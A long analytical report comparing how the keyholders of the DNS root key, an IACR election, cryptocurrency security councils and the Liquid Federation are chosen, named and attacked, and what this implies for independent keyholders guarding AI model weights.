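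Dan Kaminsky, a security researcher known for discovering a serious flaw in the DNS, held one of the recovery shares until he died in 2021, and his successor took the seat in 2022. If nobody could have used Kaminsky's card in the meantime, six shares remained and five were needed, so losing two more would have made the backups useless. The transcript of ICANN's *DNSSEC and Security Workshop (3 of 3)* (2021) records a public talk that October by Kim Davies, the head of IANA, about what happens when a share holder is no longer available. If an unnamed keyholder had died, the number of usable shares could have fallen in the same way without anyone outside knowing.

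### ICANN chooses its own keyholders

ICANN's review in January 2014 covered the first 14 ceremonies. By then, ICANN had not removed any keyholder for lack of integrity or trustworthiness, for taking a conflicting job, or for being unable to serve, though one had resigned.

This is a good record, but it covers only three and a half years, and ICANN was reviewing its own programme. There may also have been no removals because nobody tried to corrupt the keyholders, or because nobody discovered that some were corrupt. IANA requires officers to report immediately anything that may have compromised their keys, but an officer who has taken a bribe won't do so, and one whose family is under threat may be too afraid to.

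The review invited comments, and the At-Large Advisory Committee (ALAC), which represents ordinary internet users within ICANN, replied with a statement under the same title. The first draft of ALAC (2014) included a question about whether the keyholder had resigned because of a conflict of interest, a lack of money, or something else. A member objected that this was none of the committee's business, and the final version omitted the question. The seat history indicates that the keyholder was Cerf, who left in 2013, but it gives no reason.

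A keyholder's replacement tells outsiders much more if the person leaving is free to explain it. A company could publish every keyholder's name and still prevent that explanation with a confidentiality clause in the contract. If a keyholder resigned over an improper order, the clause would hide the reason, which is what the public most needed to know.

The committee was divided over how long keyholders should serve. Some members thought the existing 21 were sufficient and saw no need for term limits or rotation. Others pointed out that the original plan set no limit, and that with 2.6 billion people online there must be enough suitable candidates. They worried about "capture", in which a company or interest group gradually gains control over a keyholder. If keyholders were to serve indefinitely, these members wanted them to disclose every potential conflict of interest as it arose. ALAC recorded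 that the committee endorsed a statement containing both views by 12 votes to 0.

ICANN has since moved towards rotating its officers. It can now retire them after five years, starting with those who have served longest. Recovery share holders still have no term limit, and three have served since 2010.

Rotation protects against outsiders who cultivate a keyholder over many years, but it gives ICANN more appointments to make. ICANN reviews the applications, arranges the background checks and chooses the keyholders, whereas some cryptocurrency projects elect theirs. ICANN also sets the retirement schedule and may dismiss an officer who fails to attend at least one ceremony a year. Because the unsuccessful candidates' identities stay confidential, nobody outside ICANN can tell whether it passed over a difficult critic for someone more agreeable.

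This may be tolerable for ICANN, because it has little to gain from misusing the root key and many engineers would notice if it did. An AI developer's leaders might have a great deal to gain from misusing model weights. If they chose the keyholders, publishing the names would let outsiders object to a bad choice, but the leaders could ignore the objection. It would be safer for someone else to appoint the keyholders, or at least to be able to veto the leaders' choices.

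Paying keyholders raises a similar problem. ICANN originally paid none of their costs, to protect their independence. The 2014 review considered whether covering their expenses would compromise them. Some committee members wanted to keep the existing system, and others proposed an independent fund that would disclose any payments. ICANN now offers airfare, accommodation and a stipend directly to any keyholder who wants them. Paying for a trip to Virginia is unlikely to compromise anyone. But a keyholder for model weights might be on call all year and need a bodyguard, which would cost much more. If the company paid, outsiders would want to know how much.

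### An exception made in public

By April 2020 the pandemic had made it difficult for keyholders from a dozen or more countries to fly to the United States every few months. On 7 April IANA amended its published rules to cover long periods when people or sites were unavailable. It would produce extra signatures in advance so that it needed fewer ceremonies. Davies gave his talk on protecting the root key "against adversity" on 15 April, and the ceremony took place on 23 April.

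A ceremony normally produces signatures for one quarter. The April 2020 ceremony produced them for three, up to the end of March 2021, more than eleven months away. IANA normally forbids signatures that expire more than 180 days ahead, so under the amended rules it keeps the later ones in secure storage and releases them to Verisign when they are due. The next ceremony, in February 2021, covered three more quarters. ICANN held two ceremonies in the 17 months from April 2020 to September 2021, instead of the usual five or six.

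The pandemic also forced keyholders to attend remotely for a time, according to ICANN. An officer watching a webcast can object to what she sees, but she can't turn her own key or inspect a seal in person. The advance signatures also let staff keep the system running for most of a year without asking the officers for anything, which largely suspended the officers' power to refuse.

Anyone could follow these changes as they happened. The policy's change log shows the amendment sixteen days before the ceremony, and the list of ceremonies shows that IANA signed for three calendar quarters at once. But the log also shows that IANA did not write down how to store the extra signatures, or which managers had to approve them, until 4 November, six months after making them.

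A company's leaders could use a real or invented emergency to get around the people who hold keys to its model weights. They might ask the keyholders to approve a year's worth of access at once, or offer to look after the key shares until travel resumed. If the keyholders' names were public, a reporter could ask each of them whether they had agreed and what the company had told them, instead of having only the company's announcement to rely on.

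The pandemic also delayed replacing the root key itself. ICANN had changed the key for the first time in 2018 and planned to do so every three years, according to Verisign's *2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover*. After the pandemic, ICANN had to generate another new key because it was switching to new security modules, and it did so in April 2024. It published the new key in January 2025, to give computers 21 months to add it to their trusted keys.

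ICANN changed the root key on 11 October 2026. Four days later it reported that the change had been completed as planned, but that some systems had been affected and it was still assessing the reports, according to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, JPRS. ICANN plans to revoke the old key on 11 January 2027.

Once ICANN has revoked and destroyed the old key, nobody has a reason to threaten a former keyholder for access to it. A developer that re-encrypted its weights under a new key could offer only part of this protection, because the old shares would still open any stolen copy encrypted under the old key.

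### A lost share in a cryptographers' election

The root keyholders have never had to answer publicly for a serious failure, but a cryptographer did in November 2025. The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), a scholarly society whose members include many leading experts on keys, was holding its annual election. Voting ran from 17 October to 16 November, according to Briefly's *Cryptology association lost key needed to run its election*.

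The IACR used Helios, an online voting system that encrypts the ballots. The three members of the election committee acted as trustees, and each held one share of the key needed to decrypt the result. All three shares were required, so no two trustees could together read individual votes or count them early. heise online's *WTF* observed that such collusion seemed a much greater risk to the society of cryptographers than being unable to decrypt the result.

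After the vote, two of the IACR's trustees uploaded their decryption shares, but the third, Moti Yung, could not because he had lost his private key. The association called this "an honest but unfortunate human mistake" in the announcement quoted in Schneier's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*. Nobody could recover the result, so the association cancelled the election and started a new one. Yung resigned as trustee, Michel Abdalla replaced him, and the IACR changed the quorum to two of three trustees, according to Slashdot's *Cryptographers Cancel Election Results After Losing Decryption Key* (2025).

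To estimate roughly how much the new rule changes, suppose each trustee has a 1 in 20 chance of losing a share and a separate 1 in 20 chance of being willing to cheat.

| Quorum | Chance that too few shares survive | Chance that enough trustees would cheat |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 14% | 0.01% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The old rule protected very well against cheating but poorly against accidents. The new one cuts the risk of a lockout to about a twentieth, but two trustees can now read the votes if they collude. Adding two more trustees would reduce both risks, but the IACR would have to find two more people who are trustworthy and careful. The choice matters more for a developer, because the IACR could ask its members to vote again, while a company that lost its only means of decrypting its weights would have to retrain the model.

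Naming the trustees worked well for accountability. The election page showed which of them had supplied a share, so members could see whose was missing. Within days they knew who was responsible, who would take over and what the new quorum was. If the trustees had been anonymous, the association could have reported a "technical problem" and let the same person serve again. But Yung's reputation was at stake and he still lost the key. A public name gives people a reason to be careful, but a spare copy or a lower quorum does more to prevent an accident.

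Publicity also can't establish why a share is missing. Nothing indicates that Yung's explanation was false, but a trustee who wanted to cancel an election, or who had been threatened, could give the same explanation, and the public record would look the same. Under the old rule, one such trustee could have forced a cancellation.

The election provides almost no evidence about coercion. The names of three trustees were public for the whole election and nobody is known to have threatened them, but hardly anyone would commit a violent crime to influence the leadership of a scholarly society. If someone had threatened a trustee, the page that made the missing share easy to trace would also have shown the attacker whether the trustee had obeyed.

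## Security councils whose members must be publicly known

Some cryptocurrency networks have security councils, groups of keyholders who can change a network's software in an emergency. Across these networks, a few dozen people, most of them publicly known, could use this power to take any user's money. A thief has far more to gain from them than from the keyholders of the internet's root key, so their record is better evidence of what happens when the holders of valuable keys are publicly known.

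These networks are rollups, which are blockchains, or shared ledgers, that process transactions more cheaply than the larger Ethereum blockchain and post a compressed record of them there. A program on Ethereum holds the users' deposits and pays them out according to that record, so anyone who can replace the program can decide who gets paid. On Arbitrum, a large rollup, holders of its ARB token can vote to change the code, but Arbitrum's *Security Council Elections 101* explains that this takes weeks by design. The security council can act at once if there is a serious bug.

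Arbitrum's council used this power in April 2026, after thieves stole from a project called KelpDAO. It froze 30,766 ETH (Ethereum's currency), worth about $71 million, that the thieves were holding on Arbitrum. According to Arbitrum's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026), the council in one step replaced a program on Ethereum with a version that could issue instructions in another user's name, moved the money without the thieves' key, and restored the original program. Nine of the twelve members had to sign, and those nine could have used the same method to empty an innocent user's account.

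### L2BEAT's standard

L2BEAT, a research group that monitors rollups, grades them by how much their users have to trust the people in charge. L2BEAT's *The Stages Framework* sets the conditions for Stage 1, the middle grade. A security council needs at least eight members, and at least 75% of them must agree before it acts, so three members can block a council of eight. The council should also disclose "the identities (or the pseudonyms)" of its members.

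The standard also fixes a problem with schemes that publish only a quorum, which don't show whether one company controls several of the signing addresses. Each member signs with an address, which works like an account number with a secret key attached. L2BEAT counts addresses controlled by the same company as one, then works out how many separate people or companies it takes to act. The documentation for Base, a rollup run by the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, adds that enough members to block an upgrade must come from outside the operator. Base needs four outside members to meet this condition and has eleven. Keyholders meant to restrain an AI company's leaders would have to meet the same condition.

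### What a pseudonym provides

L2BEAT's standard lets members serve under assumed names, but L2BEAT is stricter when it votes. In *Security Council Elections*, which explains its choices in one Arbitrum election, L2BEAT says it wants members to be publicly known so that they risk their reputations if they misbehave or fail to act in time. It makes an exception only for well-known anonymous people with exceptional reputations.

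One member who might qualify is zachxbt, a pseudonymous investigator of cryptocurrency thefts who won a seat on Arbitrum's council in the September 2025 election. Arbitrum credits zachxbt with recovering more than $250 million for victims of cybercrime. A single scandal could ruin a reputation that took years to build, which makes a bribe less tempting. Someone who exposes thieves also has a reason to keep their home address private.

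But a pseudonym hides a person's debts, relatives and other jobs. It can also hide that one person holds two seats, and L2BEAT can't count two addresses as one if it doesn't know they share an owner. Arbitrum's foundation runs a compliance check on every candidate and removes those who fail, according to Arbitrum's *[Constitutional] AIP*, so it probably knows who the pseudonymous members are. But the foundation is one of the two organisations that L2BEAT wanted the members to be independent of.

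An employer's name can be more useful than a legal name. Arbitrum lists another member only as gzeon but adds that gzeon is an engineer at Offchain Labs, whose team founded Arbitrum, so readers can exclude gzeon when they count independent members.

Pseudonyms would suit few keyholders for model weights. A retired judge or professor has earned a reputation under a legal name and could not rely on it under a pseudonym. Language models can also more easily identify the person behind a pseudonym that has a long record online.

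### Who chooses the members

L2BEAT's *Security Councils in Practice* (2026), a review published in July, compares five councils. The table adds Base.

| Council | Quorum | Blocking group | Who chooses the members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrum | 9 of 12 | 4 | Token holders, six seats at a time |
| Optimism | 10 of 13 | 4 | Voters, but the sitting council must hand over the keys |
| Celo | 6 of 8 | 3 | No elections and no fixed rotation |
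| Taiko | 7 of 9 in an emergency | 3 | The company, which chose some of its own staff |
| Scroll, until June 2026 | 9 of 12 | 4 | The Scroll Foundation |
| Base | 9 of 12, counting Coinbase | 4 | Base publishes selection criteria |

The members of Arbitrum's security council are publicly known and serve for a year. L2BEAT reports that the rollup's operator can't count on any of them to sign automatically, and that they often debate proposals at length. In August 2026 token holders were voting on whether to lengthen terms to two years, because elections every six months were tiring out voters and candidates.

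The public can easily follow replacements on Arbitrum's council. Voters gave one seat to Gauntlet, a financial research firm, with Ryan Wegner as its signer. John Morrow replaced Wegner in December 2025, as Arbitrum's *Non-emergency action to facilitate key rotation of Security Council* (2025) announced. Gauntlet resigned in July 2026, and the council gave the seat to Patrick Collins of the security firm Cyfrin. Arbitrum's *Key Rotation* (2026) names those involved and includes the new signing addresses and messages signed with the incoming members' keys. Anyone could see that the seat had three signers in less than a year. But voters did not vote on Morrow or Collins, because Arbitrum's constitution lets nine council members fill a vacancy until the next election.

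Optimism also holds elections, but its software doesn't enforce the results. The sitting council has to sign the transactions that remove old members and add new ones. Optimism's *Security Council Communication Thread* (2026) describes the council preparing to do this for two newcomers in February 2026. A council that disliked a winner could refuse to sign, but people would notice because the winners' names are public.

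Optimism's council can't change the code alone, because the Optimism Foundation also has to sign. Celo's council shares control with a company, cLabs, in the same way. If an AI developer kept one essential key and its keyholders held the other, a thief who captured every keyholder would still need the developer's key.

Base publishes less about individuals. Its list from February 2026 has five individuals, some under pseudonyms such as Toady Hawk, and six firms. For each firm, it gives the country where the signer lives but withholds the signer's name to protect privacy and improve security. Readers can still learn a good deal about the members' independence. At least four of the six firms offer products that run on Base, one of the individuals used to work in Coinbase's legal team, and another helped to build Base. A small business that depends on Coinbase's network might hesitate to defy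 Coinbase, and a reader can see that without knowing who signs for the firm. Such a firm may still be willing to refuse a bad upgrade, since its own customers could lose money. Naming the country weakens the signer's protection, because a small firm may have only one employee in Japan, for example.

L2BEAT keeps its own signer's name confidential, which it says makes that person harder to target. In L2BEAT's *Security Council Self-Nomination*, an application to keep its seat on Optimism's council, a delegate asked how it chose its signer and held that person to account. L2BEAT replied that it would have preferred to divide the seat among three colleagues, any two of whom could sign. It also argued that it would hold the signer accountable itself because its reputation was at risk.

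A firm's name is enough to reveal its interests, but a briber would approach the person who signs. The signer's colleagues at L2BEAT might notice if the signer suddenly became rich, but outsiders would not know whom to watch. Dividing the seat among three people helps, since a briber would have to corrupt two of them.

### Signatures are public, refusals are not

When a council member approves a change, the signature goes onto the blockchain, where anyone can see which address produced it. Base publishes the addresses of ten of its eleven outside members, so people can check which of those ten approved an upgrade.

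When a member of Arbitrum's security council doesn't sign, the member may have objected, been unavailable, or not been needed, since only nine of the twelve members have to sign. L2BEAT thinks this ambiguity helps members resist pressure. The council can veto a proposal that token holders have approved, but only if nine members sign the veto. If the operator wants a veto and four members don't, they can block it by not signing, and the operator can't tell whether they were opposed or unavailable.

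A keyholder for model weights could quietly refuse a chief executive's request. But the public would miss a warning, because three keyholders who had refused an improper order would appear to be away.

Scroll published its members' names but kept the list of which address belonged to whom in internal documents. Outsiders could count the signatures on an upgrade without knowing who had signed. This protected members less than a secret ballot would, because an extortionist could make a member prove which address was hers by signing a test message. Scroll's team, which was best placed to put pressure on members, already had the list and could see who had cooperated.

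### The end of Scroll's council

Scroll's security council may have been less independent than its member list suggests. Scroll's *Security Council Announcement* names twelve members and their affiliations, and only two of them worked for Up Labs, the company developing Scroll. Any four of the other ten could have blocked an upgrade. However, the Scroll Foundation appointed the members and could remove them during their terms, according to Scroll's *Security Council*.

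In April 2026 Scroll's team proposed dissolving the council because it cost too much for how little the rollup used it. Scroll's *Governance Update* gave the address of the multisignature wallet that would take over but not the names of its signers. Delegates, who vote on behalf of token holders, asked who the signers were, how many had to agree, and whether any were independent. One delegate said the team seemed to have decided already.

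On 1 June Scroll replaced the council with four signers from its own team, any three of whom could act, according to L2BEAT's *Scroll*. L2BEAT lowered the rollup's grade to Stage 0. The team had written that the change needed the council's support, which suggests that four members could have stopped it. L2BEAT, which held a council seat, says in its July review that the team decided to remove the council. It would have preferred a vote by token holders and at least 30 days' notice. Because Scroll never published whose address was whose, outsiders can't tell from the signatures which members approved the change.

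Scroll's team could abolish the council openly and give an ordinary business reason, so it had no need to replace members quietly. An AI developer could remove its keyholders in the same way by citing the cost. Because the members' names were public, Scroll's delegates could compare the new arrangement with the old one, but they had no power to prevent the change. Keyholders for model weights would be in a stronger position if they held the only key, since the company would need them to unlock the weights once more before it could do without them. But the company could wait until they unlocked the weights for a legitimate request, then keep a decrypted copy.

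Scroll's team could also harm users without going through the council. In 2026, the team raised two fee settings over six days, and users paid a lot in excess fees. According to L2BEAT, the council was formally responsible for protecting users from this kind of abuse, but it had not been assigned to monitor the settings and had no tools to do so.

### Can someone buy the seats?

L2BEAT concludes that councils become "genuinely capture-resistant" when their members are elected, rotating, publicly known and technically capable. It has observed these councils closely, but it is also assessing its own colleagues. According to its application to Optimism, L2BEAT members sit on councils or similar bodies at Arbitrum, Polygon, Scroll and zkSync.

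The security firm blockful tested the election part of this claim. While running in an Arbitrum election, it bought votes for 1.4 ETH (a few thousand dollars) through LobbyFi, a service that sells the use of other people's voting power. It announced the purchase and promised to resign if it won. Delegates with votes in reserve then pushed it out of the top six. The delegate firm Entropy accused blockful of risking Arbitrum's credibility for a spectacle. In blockful's *[DAO Discussion] Governance Security*, the firm replied that it had warned of the danger privately months earlier, without result.

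Blockful estimated that a guaranteed seat would take about 30 million ARB, then worth $8.5 million. Four seats, enough to block the council, would cost $34 million at that price. Renting votes might be much cheaper. CryptoSlate's *User spends $10k to control $6.5M in votes on Arbitrum DAO* reports an earlier case in which votes cost about 0.15% of the value of the tokens behind them. At that rate, renting the votes for one seat would cost about $13,000, if enough were on offer.

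Controlling the council takes nine seats, and only six are open at a time, so someone seeking control would have to win at least two elections. Because candidacies are public, delegates would have months to notice the attempt. But the delegates in blockful's case were reacting to a buyer who had announced itself. A more careful buyer would put forward candidates with real careers in security and have them campaign normally.

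Another weakness, visible because the lists are public, is that some people serve on several councils. Emiliano Bonassi, for example, sits on both Arbitrum's and Optimism's. Anyone who corrupted him would gain a signature on each. If the names were secret, outsiders might think two councils were separate when both depended on the same few people.

It is hard to tell how much of the councils' good record is due to public names, because L2BEAT's standard is that every council should disclose its members, which leaves no obvious group of secret councils for comparison. L2BEAT found that Scroll's members were very hard to deceive, even though nobody had elected them, and attributed this to their skill, independence and variety. Those qualities did not protect the council from the team that had appointed it. Skilled members seem to be the main defence against outsiders, while protection from the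 operator depends more on who can appoint and dismiss them. Public names help people judge both the members' skill and the operator's power over them.

### Thieves who deceive signers

L2BEAT also claims that criminals often target people who sign for multisignature wallets but have not yet succeeded against a security council. But three months before the review appeared, thieves took about $285 million from Drift, a trading platform on the Solana blockchain, by deceiving members of what Drift called its Security Council.

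The council had five members, and any two could act. In the autumn of 2025, people posing as a trading firm approached Drift's contributors at a conference. Over the next six months they sought out "specific Drift contributors, in person" at conferences in several countries, according to Drift's statement, which ibw.se.ro republished. Two council members eventually signed transactions without realising that these gave the thieves control of the platform. Crowell & Moring's *Drift Protocol Exploit* explains that a Solana transaction normally expires about 90 seconds after signing, but the thieves used a feature that keeps it valid indefinitely.

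Drift made a routine change to the council's membership shortly before the theft on 1 April 2026. The change might have made the thieves' preparations useless, but Four Pillars found that by the day before the theft, the thieves again had access to two of the five signers.

Drift is not a rollup, and its 2-of-5 rule was far below L2BEAT's standard, so L2BEAT's claim can still be true of the councils it reviewed. A larger quorum makes theft much harder. If a thief has a 1 in 5 chance of fooling any one signer, independently of the others, he would get at least two signatures out of five about 26% of the time, but at least nine out of twelve only about once in 16,000 attempts.

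That calculation fails if one trick can fool everyone. In 2025 North Korean hackers stole nearly $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit, the largest cryptocurrency theft until then, according to Fortune's *Latest crypto hack sees thieves make off with $280 million from Solana* (2026). They had tampered with the web page where Bybit's signers reviewed transactions, so the signers saw an ordinary transfer while approving something else. More signers relying on the same page would not have helped.

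Thieves have also exploited quorums where a single company or laptop gave access to enough signatures. In 2022, the Ronin network required five of nine signatures. One company, Sky Mavis, ran four of the signing computers and still had permission to use a fifth signature from a partner, so thieves got all five by breaking into Sky Mavis. *North Korea terrorism creditors move to seize Arbitrum frozen Kelp DAO ETH*, from index.vn, links this theft and the Bybit theft to the same North Korean group. In June 2026, thieves stole $36 million from Humanity Protocol, where enough keys to meet the quorum were on one laptop, according to QuillAudits' *Multisig hack timeline*.

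The last column below is an inference from how each theft worked.

| Theft | Loss | How the thieves got approval | Would secret names have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ronin, 2022 | About $600 million | Broke into a company that could supply five signatures | Little; they needed to know the company |
| Bybit, 2025 | Nearly $1.5 billion | Altered the page the signers relied on | No |
| Drift, April 2026 | About $285 million | Befriended contributors and deceived two signers | Perhaps, by slowing them down |
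| Humanity Protocol, June 2026 | $36 million | Found a quorum of keys on one laptop | Only by hiding the laptop's owner |
| Binance, October 2026 | $6.3 billion | Got automated systems to sign | No |

The Binance theft is the largest on record. *How the Biggest Theft in History Happened* (Donnelly, 2026) explains that the exchange's own systems signed every transaction the thieves wrote. Nobody stole its keys, and the wallets involved were designed to pay out without a person's approval.

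Knowing whom to deceive mattered more in the Drift theft than in the other cases. It isn't clear whether the five signers' names were public or the thieves worked them out by getting to know the team, but a group willing to spend six months at conferences could probably have worked them out. Keeping the names secret might have delayed the thieves by some weeks, whereas requiring four of the five signatures would have forced them to deceive twice as many people.

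These thefts involved deception and hacking, often by state-backed groups, so they are poor evidence about the risk of violence. Kidnappers who have attacked cryptocurrency owners depended much more on knowing a name and a home address than these thieves did. A kidnapper would still struggle to steal funds by coercing a council member, because one signature out of nine cannot approve a transaction and the other signers would examine it.

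L2BEAT found that almost all of Arbitrum's members check proposals with their own software, and Scroll's members often found mistakes in the instructions the team gave them. Checking takes time, and Arbitrum's council usually needs at least 24 hours to act. L2BEAT warns that an attacker could invent an emergency to rush the members. Keyholders for model weights would also need to be able to check for themselves which machine would receive the key and what software it was running. A famous keyholder who can't do this and relies on a screen supplied by the company could approve a theft without realizing it.

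### A court order for the council

Being known also exposed Arbitrum's members to a lawsuit. After the council froze the KelpDAO money, people with old American court judgments against North Korea tried to claim it, arguing that it was North Korean property because North Korean hackers had stolen it. Their lawyer, Gerstein, in *[Constitutional] AIP*, posted a notice on Arbitrum's forum that forbade moving the money, with contempt of court as the penalty.

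A federal court in New York had approved a plan to deliver the notice, partly by mailing copies to the council's members. The members could be personally liable if the money moved too soon, according to Bankless' *Arbitrum Faces Restraining Order as North Korea Victims Target Seized KelpDAO Funds*. By late May, token holders were voting on an amended plan to release the money in line with a court order, according to Arbitrum's *19 May, 2026* (2026).

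Secrecy would have made the members harder to reach, although a court might have ordered the foundation to identify them. A court that knew who the keyholders were could more quickly order them to refuse if a company's leaders tried to unlock a model for an illegal purpose. But a government that wanted the weights for itself could also use the courts to pressure the keyholders.

Where the keyholders live affects how much one government can do. On Base's list from February 2026, five of the eleven outside signers were in the United States, two were in Canada, and Japan, Brazil, Portugal and Britain had one each. Even with Coinbase's help, the North American signers could supply only eight of the nine signatures needed for an upgrade. But any four members can block an upgrade, so an American court could stop every upgrade by ordering the five signers in the United States not to sign.

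A developer could prevent this by keeping the number of keyholders in any one country smaller than a blocking group. If unlocking the weights took 9 of 12 keyholders, the limit would be three per country, and any nine would come from at least three countries. Outsiders could check the limit from a list of the keyholders' countries, without their names, if they had reason to trust the list.

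## Unnamed keyholders in cryptocurrency custody

Fifteen companies hold keys to the bitcoin behind Liquid, a network that traders use to move bitcoin faster than the main Bitcoin blockchain allows. Blockstream, which developed Liquid, says the companies are spread around the world. Outsiders can't check this, as they can for Base's council, because Liquid's technical guides don't list the companies or their countries. Regulated custodians, which store cryptocurrency for customers, usually disclose just as little about the staff who hold their keys, though regulators can find out who those staff are. An AI developer that kept its keyholders' names confidential would be asking the public to trust it in a similar way.

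### How Liquid guards its bitcoin

Liquid is a sidechain, a separate blockchain whose coins, called LBTC, represent bitcoin locked up on the main Bitcoin blockchain. A user sends bitcoin to a wallet controlled by the Liquid Federation, an association of more than 80 companies, and receives the same amount of LBTC. Only members can turn LBTC back into bitcoin directly, so everyone else has to go through a member.

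Blockstream's *How does the Liquid Federation's multisig work?* explains that 11 of the 15 operators must sign before any bitcoin leaves the wallet, so five of them can block a withdrawal. Each operator runs a server with an attached hardware security module that holds the key. The operators' machines sign ordinary withdrawals without an employee examining them, after checking that the member has destroyed the right amount of LBTC and that the bitcoin is going to an address on an approved list. The Liquid Federation's *Technical Overview* puts the usual processing time at 11 to 35 minutes. Adding an address to the list takes three days, which gives the operators time to notice an intruder.

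If five operators permanently lost their keys, the other ten could never move the bitcoin. Liquid therefore has three emergency keys, which work only on bitcoin that has not moved for a set period. That period is about 28 days for new deposits and about 14 days for change left over from a withdrawal. When bitcoin has not moved for seven days, the operators' machines send it back to their own wallet, which restarts the period. If the whole network stopped, the emergency keys could move some of the bitcoin after one week and all of it after four weeks.

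### Which of the keyholders have names

| Group | What its members can do | What the public can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Member companies, more than 80 | Redeem LBTC and vote for the boards | The companies' names |
| Board members, 15 seats | Admit members, guide technical plans, set policy | Each person's name, job and employer |
| Operators, 15 | Move the bitcoin, if 11 sign | Some of the companies |
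| Holders of the three emergency keys | Move the bitcoin after a delay | That Blockstream holds the keys |

The Liquid Federation's board members are easier to identify than the operators of its signing devices, who have more direct control over the bitcoin. When the Liquid Federation (2025) announced its board election results, it named all fifteen winners, including the chief executives of SideSwap and JAN3, but it mentioned the fifteen operators only as a group. The equal numbers are a coincidence, since a board member's company does not have to run a signing device.

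Some operators are public. In *Liquid Recap and FAQ*, Blockstream says it runs one of the devices and doesn't control the others. In 2024 the Liquid Federation announced that Nym Technologies, a privacy company, had become one of the fifteen operators and was running its device in Switzerland. Battosai, a pseudonymous defender of Liquid, wrote that the operators "are publicly known", but cited only the Nym announcement. Blockstream's *What is a Liquid Network functionary?* ("functionary" is Liquid's word for a signing device) has a section on who operates the devices, but it says only that each belongs to a single member. The operators' identities are therefore better described as unpublished than as secret, and some of the companies might well confirm their role if a customer asked.

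None of these documents explains why it omits the list. The closest thing to a reason is the federation's explanation of why the servers communicate over Tor, a network that conceals where internet traffic comes from. Tor hides the servers' internet addresses so that attackers can't flood them with traffic or locate them. That is a good reason to hide where the servers are, since the operators designed them so that nobody, including a robber, can change the software without being there in person. It is a weaker reason to hide a company's name, and the federation evidently didn't think it was too dangerous to name Nym and its country.

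A rough calculation shows how much the missing list might slow an attacker. Suppose he knows that two of the 81 members in 2025, Blockstream and Nym, are operators, and he investigates the other 79 in random order. On average, he would have to investigate about 51 to find the nine more operators he needs for a quorum of 11, but only about 17 to find the three more he needs to halt the network. A sensible attacker would do better by starting with the larger companies. He could also break into one operator's email to find the others, since Blockstream says the operators are "known to each other".

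The operators know who the others are, which provides some safeguard. An operator that learned a rival had bought two others could object or leave. But customers have no list of operators from which to judge whether five of the fifteen would defy Blockstream. L2BEAT's disclosure rule calls for such a list, but it applies only to rollups, and Liquid isn't a rollup.

### The emergency keys in June 2020

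On 25 June 2020, for about an hour, the holders of Liquid's emergency keys could have taken 870 bitcoin, then worth about $8 million. James Prestwich, founder of the software company Summa, noticed the problem and made it public. The bitcoin had been in a queue since 11 June, according to CoinDesk's *Blockstream's Liquid Network Sent $8M in BTC Unsafely, Says Bitcoin Developer* (2020), and the operators had let its timelock expire. Any two of the three emergency keys could have moved it. The 15 operators then moved it in the usual way, with 11 signatures, and nobody lost anything.

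Prestwich said the episode contradicted Liquid's documentation, under which the emergency keys would work only after the network had been down for thirty days. In his view, "Blockstream's administrator backdoor activated", and for that hour the safety of the bitcoin depended on trusting the company. He was an adviser to Keep, which had just launched its own bitcoin-backed token, so he had some interest in a competitor looking bad.

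Neil Woodfine, Blockstream's marketing director, replied that this was a known issue. The security modules and the servers they were attached to used different time limits, and the network's growth and the pandemic had made the modules hard to update. He expected to finish the updates by the end of the year. "Despite the issue, the funds are always safe," he said.

Whether Woodfine was right depended on who held the three keys, and CoinDesk reported that the holders were anonymous. A theft would have required two of them to conspire within an hour. That is very unlikely if they were independent people on three continents, but if they were employees who reported to the same manager, the manager might have been able to arrange it with two phone calls. Outsiders could not tell which case was closer to the truth. They also couldn't ask the holders whether they had known about the problem, or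 whether it had happened before, which Prestwich considered an open question.

Blockstream has since said that it holds all the emergency keys, keeps them offline in several parts of the world, and lets only a limited number of staff reach them. The emergency keyholders are therefore not independent, because one company can supply the whole quorum. Publishing the names of the staff would add little for customers, who already know that they work for Blockstream, and it would give a kidnapper the names of people who might together be able to move several thousand bitcoin. However, the kidnapper would first have to stop the network for a week, unless another timing error made the keys usable sooner.

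The episode shows why a list of keyholders shouldn't be taken too literally. If an AI developer published the names of 15 admirable keyholders but also kept a recovery key, the public would learn very little from the names unless the developer disclosed who held that key and what would make it usable. Any delay before the key became usable would matter as much as who held it. At Liquid, a delay was supposed to keep the company from accessing the money, but it failed because nobody had got round to a software update.

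### False coins in September 2026

On 6 September 2026, attackers withdrew about 4,000 bitcoin, worth about $320 million, from Liquid. Blockstream's *Liquid Security Incident* (2026) reported the same day that no key had been compromised. The attackers had not deceived anyone either. All the signing devices had worked as designed, but the operators' shared software had accepted LBTC that should not have existed.

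Liquid hides the amounts in its transactions, so the software can't add up the coins going in and out. Instead, it uses one cryptographic check to confirm that the two sides balance and another, called a range proof, to confirm that no amount is negative. Narula (2026), writing the day after the theft, explains that without the range proof, someone with 10 coins could split them into 4,010 coins and minus 4,000 coins. The two sides would still balance, and the thief could throw away the negative part and keep the 4,010 coins.

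Checking a range proof is slow, so the software stored the results of earlier checks under labels. CertiK's *Liquid Network Incident Analysis* traces the theft to these labels, because two different proofs could have the same one. The attackers first submitted a valid transaction and then a false one with a matching label. The software skipped the check on the false one, which gave the attackers about 3,998 new LBTC.

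The attackers exchanged the false coins for real bitcoin through SideSwap, a member company that handles withdrawals for people who aren't members. The operators' machines correctly confirmed that the LBTC had been destroyed and that SideSwap's address was on the approved list, and at least 11 devices signed. SideSwap then forwarded the bitcoin to the attackers, even though it had received nearly everything the network held.

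The theft is not evidence for or against keeping operators' identities secret, because the attackers did not need to find an operator and a complete public list of them would not have made the attack any easier. The names could have mattered only afterwards. Narula asks who might be sued over the loss and mentions the network's members, Blockstream and the exchanges that supported Liquid. Customers who wanted to bring a claim against the companies that approved the withdrawal, or to ask why none of them had set a limit, would first have had to find out which companies they were.

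The approvals turned out not to be independent. Some years earlier, the Liquid Federation had argued that a thief would have to break into 11 devices around the world in person, or corrupt 11 operators, which it considered implausible. It added that even with all 15 devices, a thief could send bitcoin only to approved addresses. Both statements were true in September 2026, but the thieves got around these protections by making a request that every device was programmed to grant. Narula remarks that 10,000 or 100,000 operators would not have made a meaningful difference.

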